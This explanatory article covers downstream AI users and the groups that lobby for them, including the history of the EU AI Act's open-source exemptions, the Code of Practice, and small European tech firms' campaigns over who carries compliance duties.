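# Downstream users of AI as an organized force in AI regulation

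## Who uses AI downstream, and how such groups can change a law

Downstream users of AI are the people and organizations that build on, deploy or rely on AI models that someone else trained. They include open-source programmers, start-ups, shops, hospitals, illustrators, and blind people who ask a chatbot to describe a photograph. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have been writing rules for AI since April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. Downstream groups, or organizations speaking for them, have tried to change many of those rules. Some wanted lighter duties for themselves, while others wanted heavier duties for the companies that train the models.

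### From the laboratory to the shop

Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model, a program that answers text with text. The laboratory is the developer, or "provider" in EU law. It may sell access to the model, or make it open-weight by publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A small software firm, the fine-tuner, trains the model further on several thousand old conversations between shops and customers so that it handles refunds and late parcels better. An integrator then connects the fine-tuned model to an order database, adds a chat window and sells the result. A furniture shop that buys the product for its website is the deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. The customer who types a question about a missing order is the end user.

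The shop may also use the system to rate refund claims for likely fraud. A customer who claims by telephone and never sees the chat window can still lose the refund because of that rating. This customer is an affected person, meaning someone on whom an organization uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes the law's duties along the same chain. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and go into many products. Its developer must document how it built and tested the model and pass information on to integrators. An integrator whose product counts as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage the product's risks and put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements. The deployer of such a product must have people oversee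 it, follow the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The furniture shop therefore has comparatively little to do for a bot that answers questions about sofas, but much more if it uses AI to shortlist warehouse staff.

Teichmann sees four principles behind this division: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control matters most in the fights over AI law. Under this principle, the more a party controls a system's design or operation, the more responsibility it should carry for preventing harm. The laboratory controls the training data and built-in safeguards, while the shop controls who uses the bot, what they use it for, and whether a person checks the answers.

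Organizations often hold more than one role in the chain. A large technology company can be developer, integrator and deployer at once. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model to give legal advice is a downstream user of the original model. It may also become the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, though its documentation should then cover only the changes it made. Teichmann lists the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider among the grey areas of the Act. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a fine-tuner as a provider if the further training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. A start-up near that threshold wants few duties for itself but wants its supplier to be required to give it full documentation.

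A single user can have conflicting interests too. A painter may sketch with an image generator and still object that its developer trained on her paintings. Users also conflict with each other. An employer who uses AI to screen job applications and an applicant who uses it to write a cover letter are on opposite sides of a law about hiring software. Anyone who claims to speak for AI users therefore represents only some of them.

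### Why most users never organize

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even when all of them are rational and agree on the goal, unless somebody coerces them or offers each a separate reward for taking part.

Suppose a new AI rule would cost each of 100,000 small shops 300 euros a year. Together they would lose 30 million euros a year, enough to fund a large campaign against the rule. But a shop that gives 100 euros barely changes the campaign's chances, and if the campaign succeeds, the shop escapes the rule whether or not it contributed. Each owner therefore does better by leaving the campaign to the others. If the same 30 million fell equally on three laboratories, each would lose 10 million and would notice if either of the others did not contribute. Olson thought small groups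 could manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would serve them best, and with the largest member contributing more than its share.

Olson explained the strength of large lobbies as a by-product of their other work. People join an organization for a service or because they must, and it then has money and members to use in politics. By this reasoning, the groups most likely to speak for downstream users are those that already existed for another purpose, such as foundations that host open-source software, trade associations, professional guilds and disability organizations. Someone with a larger stake may also fund the lobbying, which is how industry-funded groups come to speak for small firms.

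Olson had economic organizations in mind and thought his theory was of little use for studying religious or philanthropic ones. Volunteers who write free software, or parents who campaign about chatbots, may well act together without any private reward.

### When scattered groups count anyway

Organization also depends on how a law spreads its costs and benefits. The political scientist James Q. Wilson based a typology on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), and DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) summarized it for lawyers. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

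| Who bears the cost | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | An AI rule of this shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable few | The public at large | Entrepreneurial | Safety tests that only the largest developers must run |
| The public at large | An identifiable few | Client | An exemption that frees one kind of developer from such tests |
| An identifiable few | A different few | Interest-group | Limits on hiring software, with employers against unions |
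| The public at large | The public at large | Majoritarian | A general rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines |

Most frontier AI laws, which target the developers of the most capable models and aim to prevent catastrophic harm, belong in the top row. The people they would protect are unorganized and mostly unaware that they would benefit, so passing these laws takes an entrepreneur, a legislator or campaigner who acts for them. The companies that would bear the costs are few and alert.

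DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection to Wilson's scheme, which matters a great deal for AI, that often nobody knows beforehand who will bear the costs and who will benefit. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, adds that politics itself shapes this distribution, so it sorts issues by which side has organized. It calls turning an unfavourable line-up into a better one "judo politics". Opponents of a duty on five laboratories gain a great deal if legislators come to believe that it will also fall on ten thousand start-ups. That belief is sometimes correct, depending on the text of the bill, for instance on whether a developer is responsible for versions of its model that others have fine-tuned.

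The same chapter allows one exception to its rule that politicians respond only to organized groups. They may also respond to a group that has not yet acted, if they expect it to be angry at the next election. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2020) bases a theory of corporate influence on this kind of anticipation. It covers companies such as Uber, Amazon, Google and Facebook, which connect very large numbers of consumers with the things they want. Political scientists usually explain business influence by lobbying and donations, or by the fear that firms will invest elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen add platform power, which a company may hold without doing anything, because politicians hesitate to regulate a service that consumers have come to depend on.

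Some companies use their own products to rally users against regulation. When cities threatened to regulate Uber, it often added a tab to its app that let riders send the city government a complaint by pressing a button. This removes most of the effort that, in Olson's account, keeps large groups from acting, but it also means that the company writes the message. According to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Google used its own services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

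The alliance depends on users voting where the decision is made. Airbnb did badly in New York because its guests lived elsewhere, so it took its case to the European Union, where it could claim to speak for travellers across the continent. A representative of the consumer group ANEC complained that officials there often treated Airbnb as the voice of consumers. Unelected regulators are also harder to sway. When Facebook urged Indians to back its free, restricted internet service, the telecommunications regulator protested that this reduced its consultation to a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and in February 2016 it ruled against the company.

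Consumers also turn against a company they had supported when an issue leads them to think as citizens or sets their interests against the company's. In Denmark, unions made the debate over Uber about unpaid tax, with videos that drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance through American internet companies helped produce a stricter European privacy law. Culpepper and Thelen still doubted that unorganized consumers, whose anger fades, could restrain these companies for long. They expected more from courts and competition authorities.

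They published before chatbots came into wide use, and their argument fits some AI companies better than others. A company whose chatbot people use every day closely resembles the platforms they wrote about. A laboratory that supplies models to other businesses resembles them less, because its customers can sometimes switch to a rival or an open-weight model and may want the laboratory regulated.

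The usual precedent for a user revolt is the defeat of two American copyright bills in January 2012, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the Protect Intellectual Property Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The Senate bill would have let the Justice Department and copyright holders seek court orders against foreign websites accused of infringement, and barred search engines from linking to them. Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills. On 18 January Wikipedia blacked out its site for a day, and several million people phoned or emailed Congress. The Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, had insisted earlier that week that a vote would go ahead (The Washington Times, 2012), but on 20 January he postponed it "in light of recent events", and the House followed. Abrams (2012), in *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill*, counted at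 least half a dozen Senate sponsors who had turned against their own bill. The timing and Reid's words make this about as clear a case of user influence as there is, but users did not act alone. Internet companies also opposed the bills, and a Google petition drew more than seven million people. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, mapped 9,757 online stories about the dispute and found a broad, decentralized campaign. They warned that it might not repeat itself, because the subject fascinated technically skilled people and the campaign only had to block one proposal in a system with many points at which a bill can be stopped. Getting a particular clause into a law that will pass anyway takes longer.

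### How to tell whether a group made the difference

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) adopts a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. Researchers look for influence by following the steps from a group's demand to the decision, by asking participants who mattered, or by measuring how close the result came to what each group wanted. Dür finds faults in all three methods and recommends combining them. In a fight over an AI law, combining them means finding out what the group asked for and when, how the legal text read before and after, who else asked for the same change, and what reasons the decision-makers gave.

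Most claims of victory run into trouble on the third of these. LAION, a German non-profit that promotes open-source AI, lobbied the EU during negotiations over the AI Act. So did President Macron of France, who wanted exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, and so did the largest technology companies, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) records. Even if the final text pleased LAION, that alone would not show whether LAION, Macron or somebody else brought it about. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that when an American agency's rule matches one group's wishes, this does not prove that the group captured the agency.

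A group's influence can also be underestimated. A group that got nothing it asked for may have prevented something worse. One that seems idle may have shaped the first draft, or may be so powerful that officials take its likely reaction into account in advance, as Dür suspects the European Commission does with farmers. Public campaigning is also a poor measure of influence. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) cites research finding that officials more often send smaller associations to junior staff or refuse to see them, so a loud campaign can be a sign of poor access. Businesses had no such difficulty getting meetings about the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the Act in 2023 as being with corporate interests. For senior Commission officials,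 the share was 86%. These figures measure access, but not its effect on the law.

Statements by the people involved also need care. Lobbyists may exaggerate their success to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and officials like to seem independent. A legislator who weakens a safety rule also has a reason to credit start-ups with the idea, since that looks better than crediting a trillion-dollar corporation. The evidence is strongest in the rare cases where a group asked early for particular wording that nobody else wanted, and that wording then appeared in the law.

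### What can happen to a safety provision

A safety provision is a legal duty meant to prevent or limit serious harm, such as a duty to test a model, report incidents or be able to shut a system down. An amendment, whoever caused it, can have one of four effects on such a duty. For example, a bill might require the laboratory to test its model for dangerous abilities and the furniture shop to audit its bot every year. Legislators remove a duty if they delete the testing requirement without assigning it to anyone else, and a postponement removes it temporarily. They move a duty if they transfer the testing from the laboratory to the integrator. They give relief to a party that controls little of the risk if they exempt the shop from auditing a model whose training it cannot inspect but keep the laboratory's tests. An amendment can also leave the duties unchanged, because it fails or concerns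 something else, such as a filing fee.

Real amendments are harder to sort, partly because advocates describe nearly all of them as relief for small firms. A firm's size is a poor guide to how much control it has over an AI system. A ten-person firm can fine-tune the safeguards out of a powerful open-weight model, and a small shop that uses a chatbot is the only party that knows how it handles refund claims. An amendment can also transfer a duty to a party that lacks the information or skill to carry it out, so that in practice no one does.

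Teichmann explains that open-weight models are exempted because a developer cannot control what others do with the weights once it has published them, so responsibility passes to whoever deploys the model. He adds that too broad an exemption could leave powerful models outside the rules, while one that is too narrow could deter useful work. Loss of control is a good argument for exempting developers from duties that arise after publication, but a much weaker one for exempting them from tests they could have run beforehand, when they still had the only copy.

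## How the EU AI Act came to exempt open-source AI, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no clause on open-source AI, meaning AI released under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Open-source developers hardly needed one, because the Commission wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, above all high-risk ones such as hiring. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for openly shared knowledge and software, pointed out in *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* that this approach treated open and closed development alike. A volunteer who put a model online had no obligations to the authorities unless somebody built it into a high-risk product. Even then, suppliers of software and pre-trained models were only expected to cooperate with the product's provider "as appropriate", according to a recital (one of the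 explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law).

The final Act of 2024 has four clauses that favour open-source AI. Most of their wording came from the European Parliament, in several rounds, and the clause that matters most for large models was added in the last days of the negotiations.

### The first exemption

In 2022 the governments of the member states, which negotiate jointly in the Council of the EU, began to draft duties for general-purpose AI systems. The duties would cover systems released in any way, "including as open source software", and would apply even to pre-trained models that someone else still had to fine-tune. That summer BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published the language model BLOOM, and the company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion. In August Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an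 American think tank, argued in a post that the EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI was counterproductive, and others took up the argument. Developers feared that scattered teams could not carry out duties written for companies, and that they would be held responsible for uses of their models that they could not control.

On 12 September 2022 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2022) proposed the first exemption. The Act would not apply to open-source AI systems until somebody put them into service or offered them for payment, and payment for technical support would count. Whoever did so would take on the provider's duties, and the original developer would have to help with only some of the information. The committee defined open-source AI systems as AI systems "including test and training data, or trained models, distributed under open licenses". This left unclear whether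 a developer who published the model but kept the training data private would qualify.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, responded five weeks later with a position paper, *EU AI Act* (2022). It made five recommendations:

- a recital stating that code and models that cannot produce output by themselves are not AI systems
- assurance that a site which hosts such code is not a "distributor" under the Act
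- an extension of the research exemption to the sharing of code and models
- deletion of the Council's clause on pre-trained models
- an edited version of the committee's exemption

GitHub's edits partly tightened the committee's clause by bringing high-risk open-source systems under the Act even when nobody paid for them. But they also added a sentence that freed open-source developers from any duty to help the companies that use their software. GitHub took that sentence from a draft that Axel Voss, the committee's lead member on the Act, had already considered. GitHub says it had been lobbying on the Act since 2021, so it may have influenced the idea earlier, but its paper came after the committee's text.

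Jordan Maris, then a policy adviser in the Parliament, has since claimed credit for the exemption. He left in 2024 for the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The Initiative's announcement, *Jordan Maris joins OSI* (2024), records three years with members of the Parliament, including work on the AI Act. In a conference talk, *Why Europe needs the OSAID* (Maris 2025), he described sitting in the negotiations "before ChatGPT was a thing" and making "the terrible mistake of asking, what about open source?" ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so his account is consistent with the committee's September text. It is only one participant's account, and he gave it while working for a group that benefits from a reputation for influence. But it is also unflattering to him, because he said the drafters did not write the exemption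 precisely enough and one or two companies used it to avoid complying with the law.

### Open components exempt, open models covered

The Council ignored GitHub and, in its position of December 2022, kept general-purpose systems in the Act. It made exceptions for research, for systems that could not serve high-risk purposes, for providers who ruled out such purposes, and for small and medium-sized firms. An open-source project could benefit only if it fit one of these exceptions. Open Future was unhappy with the Council's position, but also with the legal affairs committee's exemption, which it thought left too little oversight of high-risk uses. A broad coalition of civil society groups meanwhile insisted that general-purpose systems stay in the Act with meaningful duties. Open Future preferred a compromise from the Mozilla Foundation, which would exempt open models if their developers published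 the information that companies further down the chain need in order to comply.

In early 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Google released Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and Bard, and members of the Parliament became more worried about the models themselves. Their draft of 23 March exempted "free and open source AI components" and provided that sharing them in an open repository would not count as placing them on the market. However, it excluded general-purpose models from the exemption and set out duties for them in a new Article 28b.

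Eight organizations asked the Parliament's negotiators to strike that sentence: GitHub, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, OpenForum Europe, LAION, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. In their April 2023 letter, which Open Future published as *AI Act open source exemption*, they used EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open language models for research, as an example. It had just released 16 models, each with 154 versions saved at different stages of training. If each version counted as a model, Article 28b would require nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database. The signatories accepted that the Act should cover every commercially deployed system and every high-risk one.

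Opponents of the exclusion lost. Parliament's committees adopted the text on 11 May with the exclusion reworded to cover "foundation models", and the full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. But the June text kept the draft's protections for makers of components, who could collaborate and publish in open repositories without triggering duties and did not have to help the companies that used their work.

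It was unclear whom Article 28b bound. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) pointed out that the article applied to foundation models "provided under free and open source licences", while a recital did not count publication in an open repository as market activity. It also counted six uses of "appropriate" in the article, which made the duties imprecise. It proposed keeping open models inside the Act but creating two levels of duty, a baseline for all foundation models and more for those that companies deploy at scale or sell.

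In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future made the two levels of duty their main request in a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They also asked for a definition of "AI component", clear protection for collaborative development in public repositories, an AI Office that consults open-source developers, and a research exemption that allows limited testing in real-world conditions.

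Their objections to Article 28b were practical. A quality management system is designed for organizations with a finished product and staff who know the law. Volunteers using a borrowed computing cluster cannot measure its energy consumption. It was also unclear who would keep a model's documentation for ten years if its developer was a group of volunteers, as EleutherAI was for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. The six still proposed a baseline of data governance, technical documentation, transparency and risk assessment for every foundation model, including open ones. The remaining duties would apply only to models that are sold or that pass a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review.

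Stability AI also lobbied that summer, in *Grassroots innovation in open models*, against excluding models from the exemption. Catelijne Muller and Maria Rebrean of ALLAI, a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, opposed a blanket exemption in their post *AIA Trilogue Topics*. They argued that it would invite false claims of openness, because nobody had defined an open-source AI component. They also warned that an exempt dataset that represents some groups badly could end up in a high-risk system and lead to discrimination. They doubted the economic argument too, since a company that wants to use unregulated components in a regulated product must bring them up to standard itself. If lawmakers did want an exemption, Muller and Rebrean asked them to define it strictly, decide duty by duty what open developers could manage, and keep a way to withdraw it when risks became too great.

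### The December 2023 deal

In the first week of December 2023 negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the rules for general-purpose models. They adopted two levels, as the six groups had asked, divided by training compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, and its developer must evaluate it and limit those risks. Every other developer has only to document the model, respect copyright and summarize the training data. The negotiators also exempted developers of open models below the threshold from the documentation requirement.

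Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) criticized the result. It argued that the two levels of obligations alone would have given open-source developers enough room. The extra exemption freed them only from documentation and transparency requirements, which any well-run open-source project meets anyway, but it allowed open models to be less transparent than closed ones. Companies could now avoid even basic paperwork by releasing models under open licences "while violating their spirit". Open Future asked the negotiators to limit the exemption to AI systems during the final editing and leave models to the two levels, but they did not.

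Open Future concluded that the law's exemption went further than the coalition had asked. That is true of the July paper but less clearly true of the April letter, which Open Future had also signed. If the Parliament had struck the sentence as the letter requested, open general-purpose models would have been exempt from the Act unless somebody sold them or used them for a high-risk or otherwise regulated purpose. The final law is stricter, because providers of even free open models still have copyright duties and, above the threshold, all the safety duties. The coalition had moderated its demands by the summer, and the final law fell between its two positions.

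### What the Act exempts

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, meaning finished applications, that are released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to Article 50, which requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark AI-generated content. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), called the exemption "surprisingly limited". It is limited because Article 50 applies to most chatbots and image generators. The marking duty remains awkward for open-source developers. In May 2026 Maris told a group of open-source foundations that he doubted whether open models could implement marking, but he thought it was enough that the duty starts only when someone places the model on the market.

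Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. People who publish tools or components under an open licence are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not.

Article 53 requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission unit that enforces these rules), give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from the two documentation duties if their licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The lawmakers kept the other two duties because, according to a recital of the Act, an open release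 does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained on. Article 54(6) also exempts open-source developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk.

Suppose a lab outside the EU publishes two models for free under an open licence, a smaller one trained with 10^24 operations and a larger one trained with 3 × 10^25. Three programmers then use the smaller model to build a free, open-source tool that ranks job applicants, and a software company offers the tool to employers under its own name.

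| Release | Duties that apply | What the open licence removes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Copyright policy; public summary of training content | Documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model; EU representative |
| Larger model | All four duties under Article 53; EU representative; notice to the Commission; evaluation, including adversarial testing; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity | Nothing |
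| Hiring tool | For the software company: risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security requirements, conformity assessment. For employers: oversight, following instructions, keeping logs | Nothing for the tool. Authors of open-source components inside it owe the company no information agreement |

The software company is in the hardest position, because it has to document a tool whose most important part came from someone who had no duty to document it. Article 25(4) helps in principle, because the exemption for components does not cover general-purpose models like the laboratory's. But a company that downloads a model from a public website may never have been in touch with its makers, and it has little to offer them in return for an agreement.

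### Who put the exemption there

The evidence suggests that the exemption for open-source AI systems originated in the Parliament. The legal affairs committee put the idea in writing in September 2022, and members who negotiated the Act later described the exemption as Parliament's own addition. Maris's account is consistent with this. GitHub and its allies supported the wording and helped refine it, but the refinements that survived, on high-risk use and the duty to cooperate, had already appeared in Voss's drafts. Mistral did not exist until 2023, so it could not have been involved at the start.

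The Parliament voted in June 2023 to keep foundation models out of the exemption, but by December the exemption covered them. In November, France, Germany and Italy had circulated a paper asking for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models, and Open Future reported that lawmakers disputed the choice between regulation and self-regulation until the very end. France and Germany each had a national company whose interests it had to consider. France's Mistral had released its first model under a fully open licence that September, so it stood to gain from the open-source exemptions that President Macron wanted. Germany's Aleph Alpha sold access to models that it did not publish under an open licence, so it stood to gain from light duties for all models below the threshold but not from the open-source clause.

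The April coalition, Stability AI and the French government had all asked for open models to be treated more leniently, and one can only guess whose request counted. Most likely, governments wanted fewer duties on models, Parliament's negotiators already had an open-source formula, and the exemption was a compromise both sides could accept. If so, the open-source groups mattered mostly because they had made the formula respectable. They had no control over how the negotiators used it, as Open Future found when it asked them to remove the clause.

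### Acceptable use and the Code of Practice

The Act left the details of the duties on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply. Independent experts drafted it between 2024 and 2025, and the Open Source Initiative took part. The Initiative found most of the first draft sensible, but objected to requirements that developers adopt an acceptable-use policy, a list of things that users may not do with the model, and that they prohibit certain uses.

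Under rule 6 of the Initiative's definition of open source, a licence may not discriminate against any field of endeavour, so a developer cannot publish a model as open source and also forbid people to use it for, say, gambling. According to the Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, developers would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source. The Initiative also argued that such policies are pointless for open models, since a user who has downloaded the weights can ignore a policy and remove restrictions. By contrast, a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

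Some developers who share AI openly still want to restrict how it is used. BigScience published BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which restricts harmful uses. For software, a group of programmers wrote the Hippocratic License, which withdraws permission from users who violate human rights. Neither licence is open source under the Open Source Initiative's rules. Bad actors may ignore such terms, but the terms give a developer something to enforce against an identifiable company.

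The Initiative raised its objection in the first round of comments and saw no improvement in the second draft. It and like-minded organizations then wrote to the chairs of the drafting groups. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made acceptable-use policies optional and no longer required open-source developers to prohibit particular downstream uses. This looks like a clear success, since the request was specific and the drafters changed the text only after the letter.

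The drafters went beyond the request, though. On the Initiative's forum, a reader asked whether the policies had become optional for everyone, in which case the large makers of closed models would be "extremely happy". Maris confirmed that they had, and said that the Initiative would have been content with an exemption for open source alone. The same draft also loosened requirements that open-source groups had not needed changed. Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council, wrote to the Commission to protest, and Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quoted their complaint that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The drafters seem to have been easing the Code generally in March 2025, so it is harder to credit the Initiative with the whole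 change on acceptable use. Its argument from the text of the licences does explain why open-source developers got an exemption of their own.

The final Code of July 2025 kept the concession. In the copyright chapter, for instance, signatories promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, while developers of open-source models need only tell users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, addressed who counts as open source, a question the Act's drafters had left open since 2022.

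### Too loose or too narrow

The fight over that question was mostly about Meta, which called its Llama models open source but attached conditions to them. On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament (30 from five party groups and one independent) sent the Commission a letter that the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025). The signatories included Voss and Brando Benifei, one of the Act's two lead negotiators. They complained that Meta prohibited using Llama to train other AI systems and required anyone whose product became highly successful to negotiate a special licence. Large companies were also withholding code and information about training data. A small firm that builds on such a model cannot judge the risks of bias, privacy violations or copyright infringement, so it cannot be confident that it complies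 with the Act. The members asked the Commission to state that these models are not open source.

The Initiative had helped to prepare the letter. Maris had said that Meta's "army of corporate lobbyists" was winning in Brussels against about seven people who worked on open source. The Initiative wanted officials to use its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, which requires developers to share their training data where law and technology allow it, and otherwise to describe it in enough detail for others to build something equivalent. Maris said that lawmakers liked Meta's simpler definition, that a model is open if its weights are, because it let them avoid the privacy and copyright problems of training data. A critic on the Initiative's forum thought that the Initiative's definition was itself weak, because a developer acting in bad faith could classify its data as private and publish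 a vague description.

The Commission sided with the Initiative on licences. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the guidelines require the developer to make no money from the model and to publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. The guidelines also disqualify models whose licences impose restrictions above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. The Initiative got less of what it wanted on training data, because a developer can keep the data private and still qualify if it publishes the summary that Article 53 requires of all developers.

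The opposite complaint is that the exemption is too narrow to help the people it was written for. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) objects that a company loses the exemption as soon as it tries to earn money from its open-source AI. This condition goes back to the committee's text of September 2022, and the coalition accepted a version of it in 2023. A start-up that gives its model away and earns its income by selling support for it would lose the exemption, while a company with a large advertising business can give a model away without ever needing to charge for it. Loose definitions and the ban on earning money therefore both favour large companies with other income, and the user limit in the guidelines is one of the few rules that work against them.

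The exemption removed less protection against serious harm than the dispute over it suggests. It removed none for models above the threshold, and below the threshold no developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities, whether the model is open or closed. Open developers below the threshold are excused from the documentation, including the record of how they tested the model and what they found. This is reasonable relief for a few volunteers, but for a large company it simply removes a duty, because losing control of a model after publishing it does not stop anyone from documenting it beforehand. Some of the work also moves to companies like the one with the hiring tool, which have less information to do it with.

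The same negotiations also removed a larger duty from developers of smaller models, whether open or closed. Under the Parliament's text of June 2023, every developer of a foundation model would have had to identify and reduce its foreseeable risks. The December deal kept this duty only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The open-source coalition had asked for two levels of duty, but in its July paper it had offered to keep risk assessment in the lower one. Makers of closed models just below the threshold gained most from the lighter rule, and they did not have to publish anything in return. The remaining duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. A developer that wrongly calls its model open source now risks a fine for failing to write the required documentation.

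## Small European technology firms, from stricter rules for model makers to delay, 2021 to 2026

Open-source developers wanted lighter duties for people who give models away. Small software companies that pay to use somebody else's model feared that the law would place too few duties on the model's maker and too many on its users. In 2022 and 2023, a large association of such firms campaigned in Brussels for stricter rules on large models. By 2025 it was campaigning to postpone the rules on high-risk products.

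### What a firm can know about a model it rents

Many small firms use large models through an API, a connection over which they send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. A company of 20 people might use such a model in software it sells for ranking job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the company has the full duties of a high-risk provider, although it has never seen the inner workings of the model that does most of the ranking.

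The company can test its own product, for example by running a few thousand old applications through the software, swapping men's names for women's and checking whether the ranking changes. But it cannot find out what text the developer used for training, how carefully anyone checked that text, or which tests the model failed before release. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* examines how this lack of information affects compliance with the draft Act. Without the training data, a firm cannot meet Article 10 on data quality or write all the documentation that Article 11 requires. It also cannot build accuracy and robustness into the model (Article 15) or vouch for the developer's risk and quality management (Articles 9 and 17). Complying would be expensive at best, and at worst impossible without trusting the developer's good faith.

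The Alliance represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized IT firms. In 2022 it proposed that providers of the most advanced general-purpose systems make them conform to European requirements "as much as possible" before selling them. Each provider would then do the compliance work once, instead of leaving hundreds of customers to attempt it separately with worse information. This argument is limited because providers do not know what their customers will build. A representative of Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklift trucks, called this a chicken-and-egg problem in an interview for Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. The Alliance therefore asked for duties to be balanced along the supply chain, and did not ask for its members to be exempt.

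The Alliance made seven demands in its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, which 60 companies and business associations signed. They included balanced duties, practical guidance, a say in writing technical standards, fines scaled to a company's size, and mandatory sandboxes, where firms can test systems under a regulator's supervision. The Alliance also warned members of the European Parliament that large technology companies were using front organizations to pose as start-ups. It had an interest in saying so, since those groups competed with it to speak for small firms.

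On its website, the Alliance describes its strategy as reducing compliance costs for companies while seeking strict regulation of foundation models. These aims were compatible as long as compliance work could be shifted from those companies to the developers of the models.

### The dispute over self-regulation in 2023

In a joint paper of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called the codes of conduct they wanted for foundation models "mandatory self regulation". According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, developers would also publish a model card, a document explaining how a model works. The three governments wanted no penalties at first and would consider them only after systematic breaches of the codes and a study of what had gone wrong, according to a Euractiv report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

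The Alliance objected shortly before the negotiating session of 6 December, in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. It agreed with the governments that start-ups and medium-sized companies should be free to develop models without heavy rules. For the largest models it wanted a conformity assessment by an outside body, arguing that their makers would otherwise "shift the responsibility for compliance to downstream users". Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) quoted its argument for dealing with compliance "at the source, where most risks for fundamental rights and safety stem from". Lawmakers would identify the largest models by computing power, number of end users and number of business users.

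Two weeks earlier, another statement had also appealed to the interests of small firms but reached the opposite conclusion. Thirty-three industry representatives, most of them heads of national technology associations such as Bitkom in Germany and Numeum in France, signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). It supported the governments' moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency requirements. It said that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact" and called for companies to settle among themselves who was responsible for what.

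The effect of that last proposal on the 20-person hiring company depends largely on how many suppliers compete for its business. If there are many, it can ask for test results and go elsewhere when it does not get them. If only a few laboratories make models good enough for the job, it will probably have to accept their standard terms. The Alliance thought the second description was right, and said that only "a handful of providers" could develop cutting-edge AI. DIGITALEUROPE called for cooperation along the chain in its statement but did not explain what a small customer could do if its supplier refused to cooperate.

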